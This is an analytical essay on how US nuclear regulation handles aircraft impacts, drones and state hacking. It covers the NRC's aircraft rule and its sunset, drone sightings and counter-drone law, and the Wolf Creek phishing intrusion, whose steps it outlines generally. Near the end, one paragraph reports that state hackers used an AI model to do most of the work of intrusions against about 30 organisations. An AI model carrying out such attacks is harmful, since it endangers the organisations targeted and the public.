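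The company keeps the full assessment and describes only the resulting design features in its application, so outsiders have little chance to check its work. NRC inspectors can examine the assessment, but opponents cannot challenge its adequacy in a licensing hearing. The company does not have to redo the assessment if airliners become larger or the threat changes.

### How the rule fits with 50.13

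In the same notice, the NRC said that an aircraft attack was "in the nature of an attack by an enemy", and cited 50.13 as one reason for leaving it out of the design basis threat. This makes the new duty awkward, because 50.13 excuses applicants from adding "design features" against an enemy attack, and the NRC was now asking for them against aircraft attacks.

A private citizen, Kent Halac, objected that operators should not have to counteract threats that were the military's responsibility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed in its *Analysis of Public Comments on Consideration of Aircraft Impacts*, but took "counteracting" to mean preventing or responding to an attack. On that reading, it could still require a design that would withstand one. This division of work is sensible and resembles the view implied by Thomas's dissent on the threat rule, that what guards can do need not decide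 what a company has to build. But the distinction is hard to find in the text of 50.13, which excuses applicants from protecting against an attack's effects as well as from fighting it off.

Two other explanations could reconcile the rules. The aircraft rule applies to the impact of an airliner without mentioning who is flying it, and an agency can make a specific exception to an older, general rule. Either explanation would mean that 50.13 protects companies from new design duties only until the NRC decides to impose one.

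### Why the NRC exempted existing plants

The NRC called the rule an enhancement beyond adequate protection. It had already concluded that operating plants were adequately protected, based on their existing designs, its studies of aircraft crashes, and the plans for coping with large fires and explosions that it had ordered after 2001. If adequate protection had required plants to withstand an airliner crash, the NRC would have had to require this of operating plants too, whatever the cost. Calling the rule an enhancement allowed the agency to consider cost, much as calling vehicle barriers prudent had in 1994.

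Cost is a good reason to treat old and new plants differently. Moving a cooling system to the other side of a building is fairly cheap during design but may be impossible after construction. The NRC also exempted plants that already had construction permits, because some were partly built. After public comments, however, it decided to require new plants to comply even if they used one of four designs it had already approved.

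Several critics thought the exemption covered the plants that mattered most, the 104 reactors then running. New York's attorney general argued that the NRC was being arbitrary, citing earlier studies of those reactors' vulnerability. Halac and an engineering firm warned that terrorists would choose the plants nobody had assessed. That could happen, but the same objection would apply to any improvement made at some plants before others. New York's criticism is stronger, because the NRC had studied only a limited number of plants in detail and kept the results secret.

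### The expiry clause

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and other agencies to put expiry dates on some of their regulations. The NRC (2025) responded in December with a single package covering hearing procedures that nobody had ever used, duplicate record-keeping rules and the aircraft impact rule. It used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes and called the aircraft rule "outdated and duplicative".

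Six of the 15 submissions on the package raised what the NRC accepted as significant objections to the aircraft provision. These submissions came from three private citizens, state agencies in Nevada and New York, and an academic institute. The NRC withdrew the provision in January 2026 and put the other changes into effect.

It reissued the provision three months later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) replies to the objections, sometimes by conceding them:

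| Objection | The NRC's reply in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ending the rule would weaken safety | The rule was never necessary for adequate protection, and applicants must still assess aircraft hazards when they choose a site |
| Plans for coping with fires and explosions are no substitute for a stronger design | The plans do cover aircraft crashes, though their purpose is "slightly different" |
| The new Part 53 was not yet final when the NRC first relied on it | This was true, but its broader risk assessments showed how the agency's thinking had developed |
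| Companies could later remove features they had added under the rule | They could change some features, but only after evaluating the effect on safety |
| The NRC had not compared costs and benefits | It would do so, and ask for public comments, before removing the rule |

The reply about site hazards is weak because the notice elsewhere describes that requirement as covering aircraft accidents. The chance of an accident depends on things like nearby airports and flight paths, but a hijacker can fly to a plant that no airliner normally goes near.

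The NRC also argued that tighter airport security and hardened cockpits had made a deliberate crash much less likely since 2009. But it had already cited hardened cockpit doors in 2007, when it left aircraft out of the design basis threat, and in 2009 it agreed with Halac that they reduced the danger but adopted the rule anyway. The doors also do not help if the attacker is a pilot. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the airliner in the French Alps.

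The fallback plans provide a better argument, because the NRC treats them as necessary for adequate protection and every plant must have them. But they depend on staff acting under terrible conditions after the crash, and the 2009 rule was meant to reduce that dependence. In the rule, the NRC also asked designers to include features that would make the plans work better, such as the extra pipe and hose. Without the rule, a company may not learn what its fire crews need until the building is finished.

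The NRC pointed to two changes since 2009 that affect cost. It has received many more applications for new reactors than the few it expected then. The large reactors of that time also had thick containments, so complying mostly meant doing the analysis. Some newer designs may not need such a containment, so protecting them against an airliner could cost much more.

Both changes also affect the rule's benefits. If companies build more reactors, the rule protects more of them, and designers most need to know what a crash would do when a reactor lacks a thick containment. The NRC responds that some of these reactors are smaller and could release little radioactive material even if badly damaged. If so, the rule's conditions may be the problem, since a design could fail them without endangering the public. The dose limit that the industry opposed in 2007, when the NRC asked for comments on its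 proposal, might suit these reactors better, which would be a reason to rewrite the rule instead of ending it.

According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to (Again) Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule*, the expiry clause took effect at once, but the aircraft requirements stay in force until 8 April 2027. They will now end then unless the NRC extends them, which it can do more than once.

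### What an assessment adds

NEPA and the aircraft rule both require an assessment, but they impose different duties. Under NEPA, the NRC could have found that an attack on the Diablo Canyon store would be disastrous and still licensed the store, as long as it had considered the finding. Under the aircraft rule, a designer who finds that a crash would melt the core and break the containment has to change the design. Neither requires a company to stop the aircraft.

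A study's value depends largely on whether anyone can still act on it. When the NRC first reviewed the Diablo Canyon store, the California Energy Commission asked how it had considered the spacing of the casks, their location and the use of earth banks to protect them. These questions were useful because the answers could have led to changes in the layout at little cost. The NRC studied an attack in 2007, after it had granted the licence, and the Ninth Circuit mentions no resulting changes to the store in its account.

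A study can also help the government defend plants. The military can worry less about the airspace above a plant that would survive a direct hit than above one where a fighter jet's late arrival could lead to catastrophe. The NRC has discussed its own aircraft studies with the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. These discussions do not oblige either department to defend a plant, but both departments learn what would happen if they failed to.

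If the aircraft rule lapses, designers can still study a crash voluntarily. But if a designer finds that a second cooling line on the far side of the building would save the core, the rule will no longer require the company to build it.

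## Drones over American plants and drone strikes in Ukraine

Siegel worried about bombers from Cuba, which would require an air force, and after 2001 the courts dealt with attacks using airliners, which would require someone else's aircraft. A small drone attack requires neither, and anyone can buy a drone. By December 2024 Americans had registered more than a million drones with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

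Cheap drones cast doubt on two premises of the 1967 rule: that weapons able to harm a plant from the air belong to states, and that a power company cannot practicably protect a plant against such weapons.

### The drone log

In October 2026 the NRC released a log of drone sightings that operators had reported to it, after a publication called The Liberation Times filed a freedom of information request. Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counts 67 reports from 28 sites in 17 states between February 2024 and March 2026.

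On 6 January 2025, guards at River Bend, a single-reactor plant in Louisiana, saw about five black, rectangular drones flying without lights roughly 100 feet above the reactor building. The guards lost sight of the drones four minutes later. DRONELIFE reports that Louisiana's governor raised the sightings with Donald Trump, then president-elect, at a dinner that month.

Surry, a Virginia plant near a large military base, had five drone incidents in December 2024. In one, at least eight drones came in two waves, and sightings continued for nearly two hours. One drone hovered about 100 feet above the area of a bullet-resistant guard post until its lights seemed to go out. On 12 December the control tower at the base confirmed a drone on radar at about 300 feet, so at least one of these sightings is supported by radar as well as a guard's account.

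The latest entry in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's log is from the Byron plant in Illinois, where staff saw a drone over the protected area at 11:10 p.m. on 24 March 2026. Nearly an hour later, security officers and local police saw two drones. The flights continued until 1:30 a.m.

None of the 67 entries identifies who was flying the drones, and the NRC has marked all of them closed and unresolved. Bowers (2024), in a set of NRC briefing slides titled *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, reports that whenever police had identified a drone's pilot, they had concluded that the flight was not malicious and had no connection with terrorism. The identified pilots are a skewed sample, because a hobbyist who flies from a nearby car park is much easier to find than somebody who is trying to hide.

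The number of reports is also hard to interpret. Almost half of them, 33, date from the eight weeks after 3 December 2024. The War Zone's *Nuclear Power Plants Report Massive Uptick In Drone Sightings* (2024) gives the NRC's running total for that year as 15 on 10 December and 26 a week later. People all over the country were reporting mysterious drones in those weeks, especially in New Jersey, and federal agencies concluded that many were lawful drones, ordinary aircraft or stars. Guards who had read the news probably watched the sky more often. There is no good baseline either, because operators did not have to report sightings until January 2024.

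The log suggests that small aircraft can fly over a reactor, sometimes for hours, without anybody stopping them or finding out who sent them. It is poor evidence that anyone is planning an attack.

### What guards may do

Someone first has to notice a drone, usually by eye and, in most logged cases, after dark. Guards can then follow it with cameras. They could learn more by intercepting the radio link between the drone and its pilot, but doing so may break federal surveillance law.

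The guards can then put the site on higher alert, as they did at River Bend. Guards at Millstone, in Connecticut, did not raise the alert level when four drones flew back and forth over the plant for less than five minutes in August 2025.

The operator must then report the flight. It has four hours to tell the local police, the FBI, the FAA and the NRC about suspicious activity, and 15 minutes to notify the NRC of an actual or expected attack. Braidwood, another Illinois plant, tried to reach the FAA during a sighting in September 2025 and got no answer. The NRC's June 2026 security proposal would let operators contact the "applicable FAA facility" instead of the local control tower, and would expressly cover uncrewed aircraft.

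After that the guards can watch the drone and help the police look for its pilot. They have no authority to shoot it down or stop it in any other way, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025), a fact sheet published during the wave of sightings. Since late 2019 the industry has also worked with the Department of Energy and the FAA to restrict flights over certain plants. These restrictions don't physically stop a drone, but they give the police a reason to act against a pilot they find.

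The obstacle is federal criminal law, which treats a drone as an aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists the statutes that have historically restricted even the police. Shooting down a drone may violate laws against destroying aircraft, jamming it may violate communications law, and taking over its controls may count as computer hacking. Some of these laws protect people on the ground and other aircraft, since a jammer can interfere with more than its target.

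### Who may bring a drone down

Congress first exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments from these laws in 2018 so they could protect certain facilities. The Defense and Energy departments have their own powers. In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence law. The act renewed the 2018 powers through 2028, as Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026) reports, and the Justice and Homeland Security departments may now also act wherever necessary to enforce the law or protect the public.

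The Act also allows state and local police to stop drones once they have the required training. This is the change most likely to matter at a nuclear plant, because guards usually call the local police first. The police must belong to a participating agency, and contractors cannot qualify, so a power company's guards are still excluded.

An interim rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 sets out the procedure. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes two levels of certification. An officer can qualify online to detect and track drones and warn their pilots. To disable or seize drones, an officer must attend the FBI's training centre in Alabama. An officer with only the first certificate may not disable or seize a drone even in an emergency. The officer's agency must give the FBI 30 days' notice of an operation and submit a signed plan a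 week before it starts. Once the agency switches on its equipment, it has five minutes to tell air traffic control.

Thirty days' notice is workable for a football match but not for an unexpected drone flight over River Bend. The rule does let police keep a standing plan for a critical infrastructure site for up to a year, but that helps only if trained officers and approved equipment are already close by. The drones at River Bend were gone in four minutes. At Byron, the flights continued for about another 80 minutes while police watched, but that was in March 2026, before the new rule existed.

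By 1 July 2026 the FBI centre had trained only 61 officers, from 46 agencies, giving priority to cities hosting World Cup matches. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the centre a bottleneck and complained that this pace would not protect important sites. Federal teams cannot easily make up the shortfall. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) notes that the government, in explaining the rule, described federal resources as insufficient for the threat.

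Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin asked Congress for still broader powers in June 2026, according to IANS's *US seeks new powers to stop drone threats* (2026). In November the Department of Transportation announced a process for federal agencies to jointly evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology. Neither step creates a duty to defend a particular plant.

Senator Tom Cotton's proposed *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Act* would extend counter-drone powers to private owners of critical infrastructure. Commercial UAV News reports that the bill specifically names nuclear generating stations and would require staff to complete federal training before using these powers. The argument for the bill, according to CBS News, is that owners are responsible for securing these sites but are often not allowed to act against a threat from the air. European governments are considering similar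 powers for utilities, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026).

Operators might come to regret it if the bill lets them bring down drones. In 2007 the NRC said it could expect more of guards who acquired better means of defence. No one can reasonably expect guards to bring down drones now, because it is illegal. If Congress made it legal, the NRC could add drones to the DBT, and the companies would have to pay for the equipment and training.

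### Why drones are outside the DBT

The NRC considered adding drones and decided against it in 2019. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Executive Summary for “Technical Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles”* describes the five steps by which its staff review a new kind of threat:

1. Screen intelligence reports.
2. Assess the threat in more depth.
3. Consult other government agencies.
4. Analyse what the weapon or tactic could do to American nuclear facilities.
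5. Gather the views of interested parties, so that the commissioners can decide whether to change the DBT.

The staff finished the second step in November 2017 and the third in September 2018. They stopped after the fourth, having concluded that nuclear plants had no "risk-significant vulnerabilities" that an attacker could exploit with drones to cause radiological sabotage or steal nuclear material. They also thought that a drone's camera would reveal no more than the DBT already assumes attackers could know, since it allows for help from an insider who knows the plant.

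Sandia National Laboratory did the technical analysis with the agency, and the full version is secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2020) later described the finding as being about "commercially available drones". Henry Sokolski, who runs a research group on nuclear proliferation, complained in a January 2025 memo to Trump that the agency had used a study limited to such drones to play down nearly 60 earlier flights over plants (Sokolski, 2025).

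The study may well have been right about the drones of 2019. A drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive will not break a thick concrete containment, and an attacker would usually have to disable several separate systems to melt the core. But commercial drones have improved since then, and soldiers in Ukraine have fitted huge numbers of them with explosives. A conclusion about commercial drones goes out of date as the models on sale change. The NRC says it keeps monitoring the technology, but it has not published a newer analysis.

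The comparison with an insider is also incomplete, because an employee who can tell attackers where the pumps are and how many guards work at night can't show them where the guards are at that moment, as a drone overhead can. In *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones*, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that drones had given terrorists new ways to defeat a plant's security. A charge too small to crack a containment might still kill the guard covering the gate. In 2024 Bowers advised operators to check which of their defensive positions a drone could attack, so the NRC takes this possibility seriously even though the DBT leaves it out.

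Lyman writes that, as of September 2026, the NRC had never required defences against drones. That could change without much public debate. *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) records that the institute sent the NRC recommendations for revising the DBT in October 2025, and that the two discussed them at a closed meeting the following February.

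The agency's earlier decisions support opposite conclusions about drones. A small drone carrying explosives resembles the truck bombs the agency added to the DBT in 1994, because an attacker needs no foreign state's help to use one. But guards cannot stop drones, just as they cannot stop the airliners the agency left out in 2007. With drones the obstacle is mainly legal, since guards could physically bring some down, perhaps with a shotgun. The Ninth Circuit's point about the government's close control of aircraft does not apply to a machine that fits in the boot of a car.

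States also use small drones. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled them into Russia in trucks and launched them at bombers on air bases far from the front. A former US Army officer cited that operation to Newsweek when asked about the threat to American sites. Air defences that face outwards, like those the AEC presumably had in mind in 1967, are little help against an aircraft that takes off a mile from its target. Guards at River Bend would have had no way to tell whether a foreign government or a local enthusiast was flying the drones overhead.

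### The strike on the Chernobyl shelter

On 14 February 2025 a drone with an explosive warhead hit the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch over the remains of the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986. Ukraine said it was a Russian Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone. Russia denied attacking the site.

The explosion made a hole of about 15 square metres in the outer cladding and started a fire in the layers beneath. The material smouldered for about three weeks, and firefighters cut some 330 openings in the cladding to reach it. Radiation levels outside stayed normal, but in December 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the shelter had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material. The agency found no permanent damage to the load-bearing structure.

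The arch had cost about €1.5 billion, most of it from foreign donors. Early estimates put repairs at tens of millions of euros, and later ones reportedly reached about €500 million. Analysts often put the price of a Shahed at between $20,000 and $50,000. Even by the lowest estimate, repairs would cost hundreds of times as much as the drone.

The drone damage to the Chernobyl arch does not show what a Shahed would do to an American reactor, because the arch is a metal-clad frame that keeps weather out and dust in, not a concrete containment. But every plant has important equipment outside its containment, such as the switchyard that connects it to the grid and the intakes for its cooling water. In its 2025 fact sheet, the NRC pointed out that American plants can withstand hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes, much as the AEC had pointed to strong containments in 1967. The arch's designers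 had also planned for tornadoes and earthquakes, but the drone still damaged it.

The Shahed fits the idea that such weapons belong to states better than a shop-bought drone does. Its warhead weighs about 50 kilograms or more, and making the drones in quantity takes a factory. Non-state groups have used similar weapons, but mostly with a government's help. Newsweek cites an Associated Press count of more than 115 drone or missile strikes, claimed by Iran or militias it backs, that damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with American equipment. If the armed forces could not keep these weapons away from their own bases, an operator should be cautious about assuming that they would protect a power station, even though the United States is much further from Iran than those bases are.

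### Barriers around Ukraine's energy sites

Ukraine has never had enough air defence to cover every power station and substation, so it has also protected equipment with three levels of barriers. The first and simplest level uses sandbags and gabions, which are wire cages full of stones, to stop fragments from nearby explosions. The second uses concrete structures around and over large transformers to protect them from drones. The third uses far heavier structures that could withstand some missiles, but these cost much more and Ukraine has completed far fewer of them.

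The state handled most of the work. Ukrenergo, the state-owned company that runs the high-voltage grid, built barriers at its own substations, and a government reconstruction agency hired contractors to build others. The money came from the national budget, Ukrenergo and foreign governments. Private energy companies also protected some of their own equipment.

Ukrainian officials say that the concrete structures have saved transformers from direct hits by drones. They were judging their own programme, but thick concrete probably does make some difference against a 50-kilogram warhead. The barriers have not prevented all power cuts in Ukraine. Reuters notes that Russian strikes have frequently caused them, which is why European officials want to do more about drones.

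Heavier weapons explain part of this. In April 2024 Russia fired 11 missiles at the Trypilska power station near Kyiv. According to President Zelensky, Ukraine shot down seven, then ran out of interceptors, and the other four destroyed the plant. Gabions would have made little difference. No one can enclose a whole power station in concrete either, because it needs chimneys, cooling water and cables that run for miles.

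### How much protection is practicable?

Some rough arithmetic shows why small drones are easier to deal with. As a rule of thumb, two explosive charges produce the same peak pressure at distances in proportion to the cube roots of their weights:

$$\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \left(\frac{W_1}{W_2}\right)^{1/3}$$

A wall that could just survive a van bomb of 227 kilograms, the low estimate for the 1993 World Trade Center attack, at 50 metres would also survive a 2-kilogram charge from a small drone at about 10 metres and a 50-kilogram Shahed warhead at about 30 metres. A company can hang a net or build a cage 10 metres from a pump house fairly easily, but keeping a Shahed 30 metres away on every side, including above, would take a very large structure. These distances ignore fragments and shaped charges, which concentrate an explosion into a jet that can pierce armour, so the real distances could be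 greater.

The NRC evidently thinks the smaller job is feasible. Bowers suggested that operators install nets, turbine grating, heavy plastic curtains or wire cages around important equipment and the routes to it. These measures are voluntary and far more modest than the steel-beam shields that campaigners once proposed against airliners. If the agency made them compulsory, the industry might appeal to 50.13 again, since a drone net is a measure for a specific purpose. The NRC could answer as it did about truck bombs.

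The best argument for the AEC's position is that barriers stop only the weakest weapons. If a cage covers the pumps, the attacking state can send a second drone through the hole made by the first, or use a ballistic missile. Barriers are useless once the defending state has lost control of the site, as Ukraine did when Russian troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022. These points are correct, and it would be foolish to make a power company prepare for a missile campaign. But, like the AEC's original argument, they justify limiting the operator's duty, not a blanket exemption.

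The NRC left drones out of the DBT because it believed they could not cause radiological sabotage, not because protection was impracticable. If they could not, requiring even a cheap net would waste money. If that belief is wrong, or has become wrong since 2019, the AEC's claim about the "full range" of modern weapons is not another reason to do nothing about small drones.

The Ukrainian case is more consistent with the AEC's argument about sharing the burden. Ukraine's barriers were practicable, but its energy companies did not have to pay for all of them. An American regulator could likewise conclude that a plant needs cages over its pumps and that taxpayers should pay for them.

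## State hackers and the Wolf Creek intrusion

A drone has to fly over a plant's fence, where a guard may see it, but a foreign intelligence officer can break into a power company's computers without leaving the office. The AEC's claim that the armed forces were the country's basic safeguard made some sense for attacks they could intercept, such as a bomber crossing from Cuba. They have no similar chance to stop someone in Moscow from breaking into a company's email server. The company owns the network, chooses the software and decides who may log in, so usually only the company can keep an intruder out. It may have to do this years before it learns whether the intruder works for a government.

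### The 2009 cyber rule

The NRC added cyber attack to the design basis threat (DBT) in 2007 and wrote a separate rule about it, 10 CFR 73.54, two years later. The text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires operators to provide "high assurance" that they have adequately protected their digital systems against cyber attacks up to and including the DBT. It covers the computers and networks associated with:

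- the safety of the reactor
- the security of the site
- emergency preparedness, including communications with the outside world
- supporting equipment whose failure would harm any of these

An operator must protect these systems from attacks that would expose or alter data, lock staff out or disrupt equipment. It must also be able to detect an attack, limit the damage and restore what the attacker broke. The rule therefore allows that some attackers may get in.

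When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) issued the rule, it explained that operators should arrange their defences in layers. Staff should be able to detect and contain an intruder in one layer before he reaches the next, and the barriers between layers should use different technologies so that a single flaw does not compromise them all. One commenter wanted a deadline, perhaps of minutes, for discovering an attack, and the agency sympathized but did not set one.

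According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's overview *Cybersecurity*, operators responded to 73.54 by isolating their security systems, and the computers that monitor and control safety systems, from outside communications. The text of the rule does not require them to disconnect anything. Ordinary office networks, which carry email and personnel files, mostly fall outside the rule.

The Nuclear Energy Institute thought the rule still covered too much. In 2014 it petitioned the NRC to limit the rule, roughly to equipment that bore on core damage or the sabotage of spent fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) refused seven years later. Plants follow guidance that contains 147 security controls, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), the agency's internal watchdog.

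The reasonable-expectation standard relies heavily on the weapons guards may carry, so it fits the cyber rule poorly. When the NRC proposed the rule, several commenters pointed out that guards do not defend computer networks, and the agency agreed that the work needed separate expertise. Federal law still limits what a company can do. The company may not break into the attacker's computers in return, so its defence is almost entirely passive. The details of the DBT are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how skilled a hacker an operator must be able to stop.

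### How the hackers got in

Wolf Creek is a nuclear plant near Burlington, Kansas. Most public information about the 2017 intrusion at its operator comes from the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021), which accuses three officers from a hacking unit in Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. Prosecutors have not had to prove these allegations at trial.

The hackers prepared for years. In July 2012 they consulted a page on the International Atomic Energy Agency's website that listed companies in the American nuclear industry, including Wolf Creek. That December they stole the usernames and passwords of more than 10,000 people from the website of a consulting firm that served the industry. In early 2014 they broke into a construction company in Michigan through a flaw in its security software. Three years later they used that access to create email accounts there for four fictitious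 people.

From these accounts they wrote to more than 3,300 addresses at over 500 companies and other organisations, mostly in the energy business. On 5 May 2017 seven Wolf Creek employees received a job application within about five minutes of each other. The applicant, "Kevin North", described himself as a controls engineer with more than ten years' experience and attached a résumé.

When the employee opened the résumé, their computer requested a file from a server that the hackers controlled. It tried to log in to that server by sending the employee's username and a hash, which is a scrambled version of the password. The hackers could then guess passwords until one produced the same hash. A firewall that blocked this kind of outgoing traffic would have prevented the theft.

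On 11 May the hackers logged in as one of the employees. Within minutes they planted a program that let them run commands on the company's computers from outside. The same day they left shortcut files in several colleagues' folders. Opening one of these folders, even without clicking on the shortcut, sent the hackers another username and hash. On 15 May they added more tools for collecting passwords, and from 18 to 29 May they used a second employee's account.

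### What they did not reach

The intrusion took place on Wolf Creek's business network, which had no direct connection to industrial control equipment. A company spokeswoman told Bloomberg that there had been "absolutely no operational impact" (The Washington Times, 2017). The company had an interest in saying so, but the prosecutors do not allege that the hackers reached the reactor's controls or safety systems.

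This is some evidence that the separation worked. A failed attempt to cross it would be stronger evidence, but the indictment does not describe one. The hackers did choose people likely to have access to control systems, so they were probably interested in more than office email.

Isolating a plant from the internet does not keep out all malware. The Office of Cyber and Infrastructure Analysis, part of the Department of Homeland Security, found nothing to suggest that an attack through the internet could make a reactor malfunction and breach its containment. That finding does not cover malware carried in on a USB stick or a maintenance laptop, though the office thought American plants had good safeguards against this. The Stuxnet malware destroyed centrifuges at the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, which was not connected to the internet either.

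State hackers can reach safety equipment. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the March 2022 announcement of the Wolf Creek charges, also describes a separate case from 2017. A programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute allegedly planted malware in the safety system of a foreign refinery. The malware was meant to let the refinery run dangerously while appearing normal, but a fault caused two emergency shutdowns instead.

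Access to the business network may also help an attacker plan a physical attack. Lochbaum, who co-wrote the 2003 article on weak plant security, told reporters in 2017 that hackers might do the most harm by stealing plant designs and work schedules for this purpose, according to the Lincoln Daily News. The indictment mentions stolen passwords but not stolen plans. The most sensitive security documents should not have been on that network, because operators have to keep them on unconnected computers.

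### Would 50.13 have excused the company?

Wolf Creek would at least have had a procedural basis for arguing, under the enemy-of-the-state rule (section 50.13), that keeping out the FSB was the government's job. Read literally, the rule covers applicants, not companies that already hold a licence. But it does cover applicants for licence amendments, and in 2009 the NRC made each operator submit its cyber security plan as one.

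If the attackers' identity decides whether the rule applies, the FSB is plainly part of a foreign government, but it is less clear that Russia was an "enemy" in 2017, since Russia and the United States were not at war. It is also doubtful that the intrusion was an attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' database of state hacking classes it as espionage, in an entry titled *Targeting of employees of companies that operate U.S. nuclear power plants*. Prosecutors, however, charged a conspiracy to damage an energy facility, and alleged that the campaign was meant to let Russia disrupt such systems "if it wished". A government can use the same stolen password for spying or sabotage, and may not have decided which it intends.

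The bigger problem is that nobody knew at the time who the hackers were. In May 2017 the sender appeared to be a job-seeker with an address at a Michigan builder. Good Morning America reported that by July some officials suspected Russia but had not confirmed it. On 8 March 2018 a government alert, CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2018), still used a neutral label in its title. A week later, US-CERT's *Russian Government Cyber Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2018) blamed the Russian government, which the law firm Hunton called an unprecedented step. The public did not learn the names of the accused officers until March 2022, almost five years after the intrusion.

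A company has to set up its firewall before the email arrives. If its duty depended on who sent the email, the engineer setting up the firewall could not know whether the duty existed. The identity reading could only help afterwards, in deciding whom to blame, and it would excuse a careless company if the intruder turned out to be Russian.

Section 50.13 probably does not excuse an operator from blocking suspicious outgoing traffic, because it covers only measures taken "for the specific purpose" of protecting against an enemy of the United States. Blocking that traffic protects a company against any thief who uses the same method.

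A test based on capability gives a simpler answer. A company can reasonably be expected to defend against the fake résumés and password guessing that the hackers used, whoever is responsible, because criminals use the same methods and many other targets stopped the hackers. Even so, Wolf Creek may not have breached the 2009 rule, because the hackers got into a network that the rule mostly doesn't cover.

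Capability is harder to apply to the same FSB unit's earlier work. Between 2012 and 2014, according to the Department of Justice, the unit broke into companies that make industrial control software and hid malware called Havex in their legitimate updates. It infected more than 17,000 devices by this and other means, and one of the doctored updates turned up on a control device at an American power plant. Installing updates promptly usually improves a company's security, but here it could install the malware. Testing each update on a separate machine first might or might not have caught it.

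Guards who see an armed helicopter can roughly judge what the attackers are capable of. A hacker's best tools stay hidden until he uses them, and an intelligence service that owns expensive ones will still send a fake résumé if that works. The DBT can therefore rank hacking techniques by difficulty, but it cannot rank the hackers by ability. Its upper limit on the threat also matters more for hacking than for physical attacks. The military is supposed to take over if attackers bring a helicopter, but the operator's own staff will still have to find and remove hackers who use a technique that no operator could stop.

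### What the government did

Around the end of June 2017, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security sent companies a report that described the campaign and its fake résumés, according to CyberScoop. This was about a month after the last known use of a stolen Wolf Creek account. The Department of Energy gave the industry technical details and advice on reducing the damage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a team that assesses events at nuclear plants and passes information between operators and other agencies, according to its *Backgrounder on Cyber Security*.

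When the Department of Justice unsealed the charges in March 2022, the State Department offered a reward of up to $10 million for information about the accused. On the same day, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022), the FBI and the Department of Energy published an advisory urging energy companies to protect themselves against the hackers' techniques. The charges are unlikely to put anyone in prison while the accused stay in Russia, but they limit where the officers can travel and show other hackers that investigators can identify them.

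The government can sometimes disrupt attackers directly. In an operation announced in January 2024, the FBI deleted malware, under court orders, that Chinese state hackers had put on hundreds of privately owned American routers. That is about as close as the government comes to defending private equipment itself, and it required a known piece of malware. The government has no general authority to monitor a power company's internal traffic, install its updates or change its passwords, so it mostly depends on the company to notice something and ask for help.

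When Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, announced charges against officers of a foreign state, she said the charges showed the "urgent ongoing need for American businesses to harden their defenses." The AEC had counted the internal security agencies as part of the country's basic safeguard, but Monaco, one of those agencies' superiors, was telling companies to rely more on themselves.

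A government takeover of the networks would not necessarily make them safer. The hackers also sent one of their fake résumés to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission account, and prosecutors list the agency among the campaign's victims and targets.

### Old flaws and new tools

The same part of the FSB, Center 16, was still at work eight years later. In August 2025 the FBI warned that its hackers were breaking into network equipment through a flaw that the manufacturer, Cisco, had patched in 2018. Over the previous year they had collected configuration files from thousands of devices at American critical infrastructure organisations, and inside some networks they showed an interest in industrial control systems. The warning did not report damage to a power plant, but it suggests that many organisations had left a publicly known flaw unpatched for seven years.

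Artificial intelligence may make such holes more dangerous. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people made a handful of important decisions.

States have traditionally had an advantage over criminals because they can pay many skilled people to work on one target for a long time. If AI models do most of that work, smaller groups can attempt the same kind of attack, and a design basis threat (DBT) that assumes a certain level of skill may go out of date quickly. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, but this helps only if they fix the flaws.

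The June 2026 proposal would not change the basic duty in 73.54. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans to cut about 19 percent of the controls from its own cyber guide, arguing that operators should concentrate on safety and security rather than general computer hygiene. This would have little immediate effect on existing plants because, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, only one of the 55 operating plants based its plan on that guide, and the other 54 used the industry's template.

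The NRC would also abolish a special procedure for reporting cyber events, which no operator has ever used. It says operators have reported incidents through the ordinary safety and security channels instead. The lack of reports under the special procedure is therefore poor evidence of how often hackers have affected a plant. In the same document, the agency says the DBT focuses on non-state actors, which is hard to reconcile with the best-known intrusion at an American nuclear company.

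### How much should a company have to withstand?

People who think companies cannot be expected to resist an intelligence service can point to the patience of these hackers, who kept their access to a Michigan builder for three years before using it against Wolf Creek. A criminal stopped by a good firewall will usually try an easier victim, but a state may want one particular plant and have no need to make a profit.

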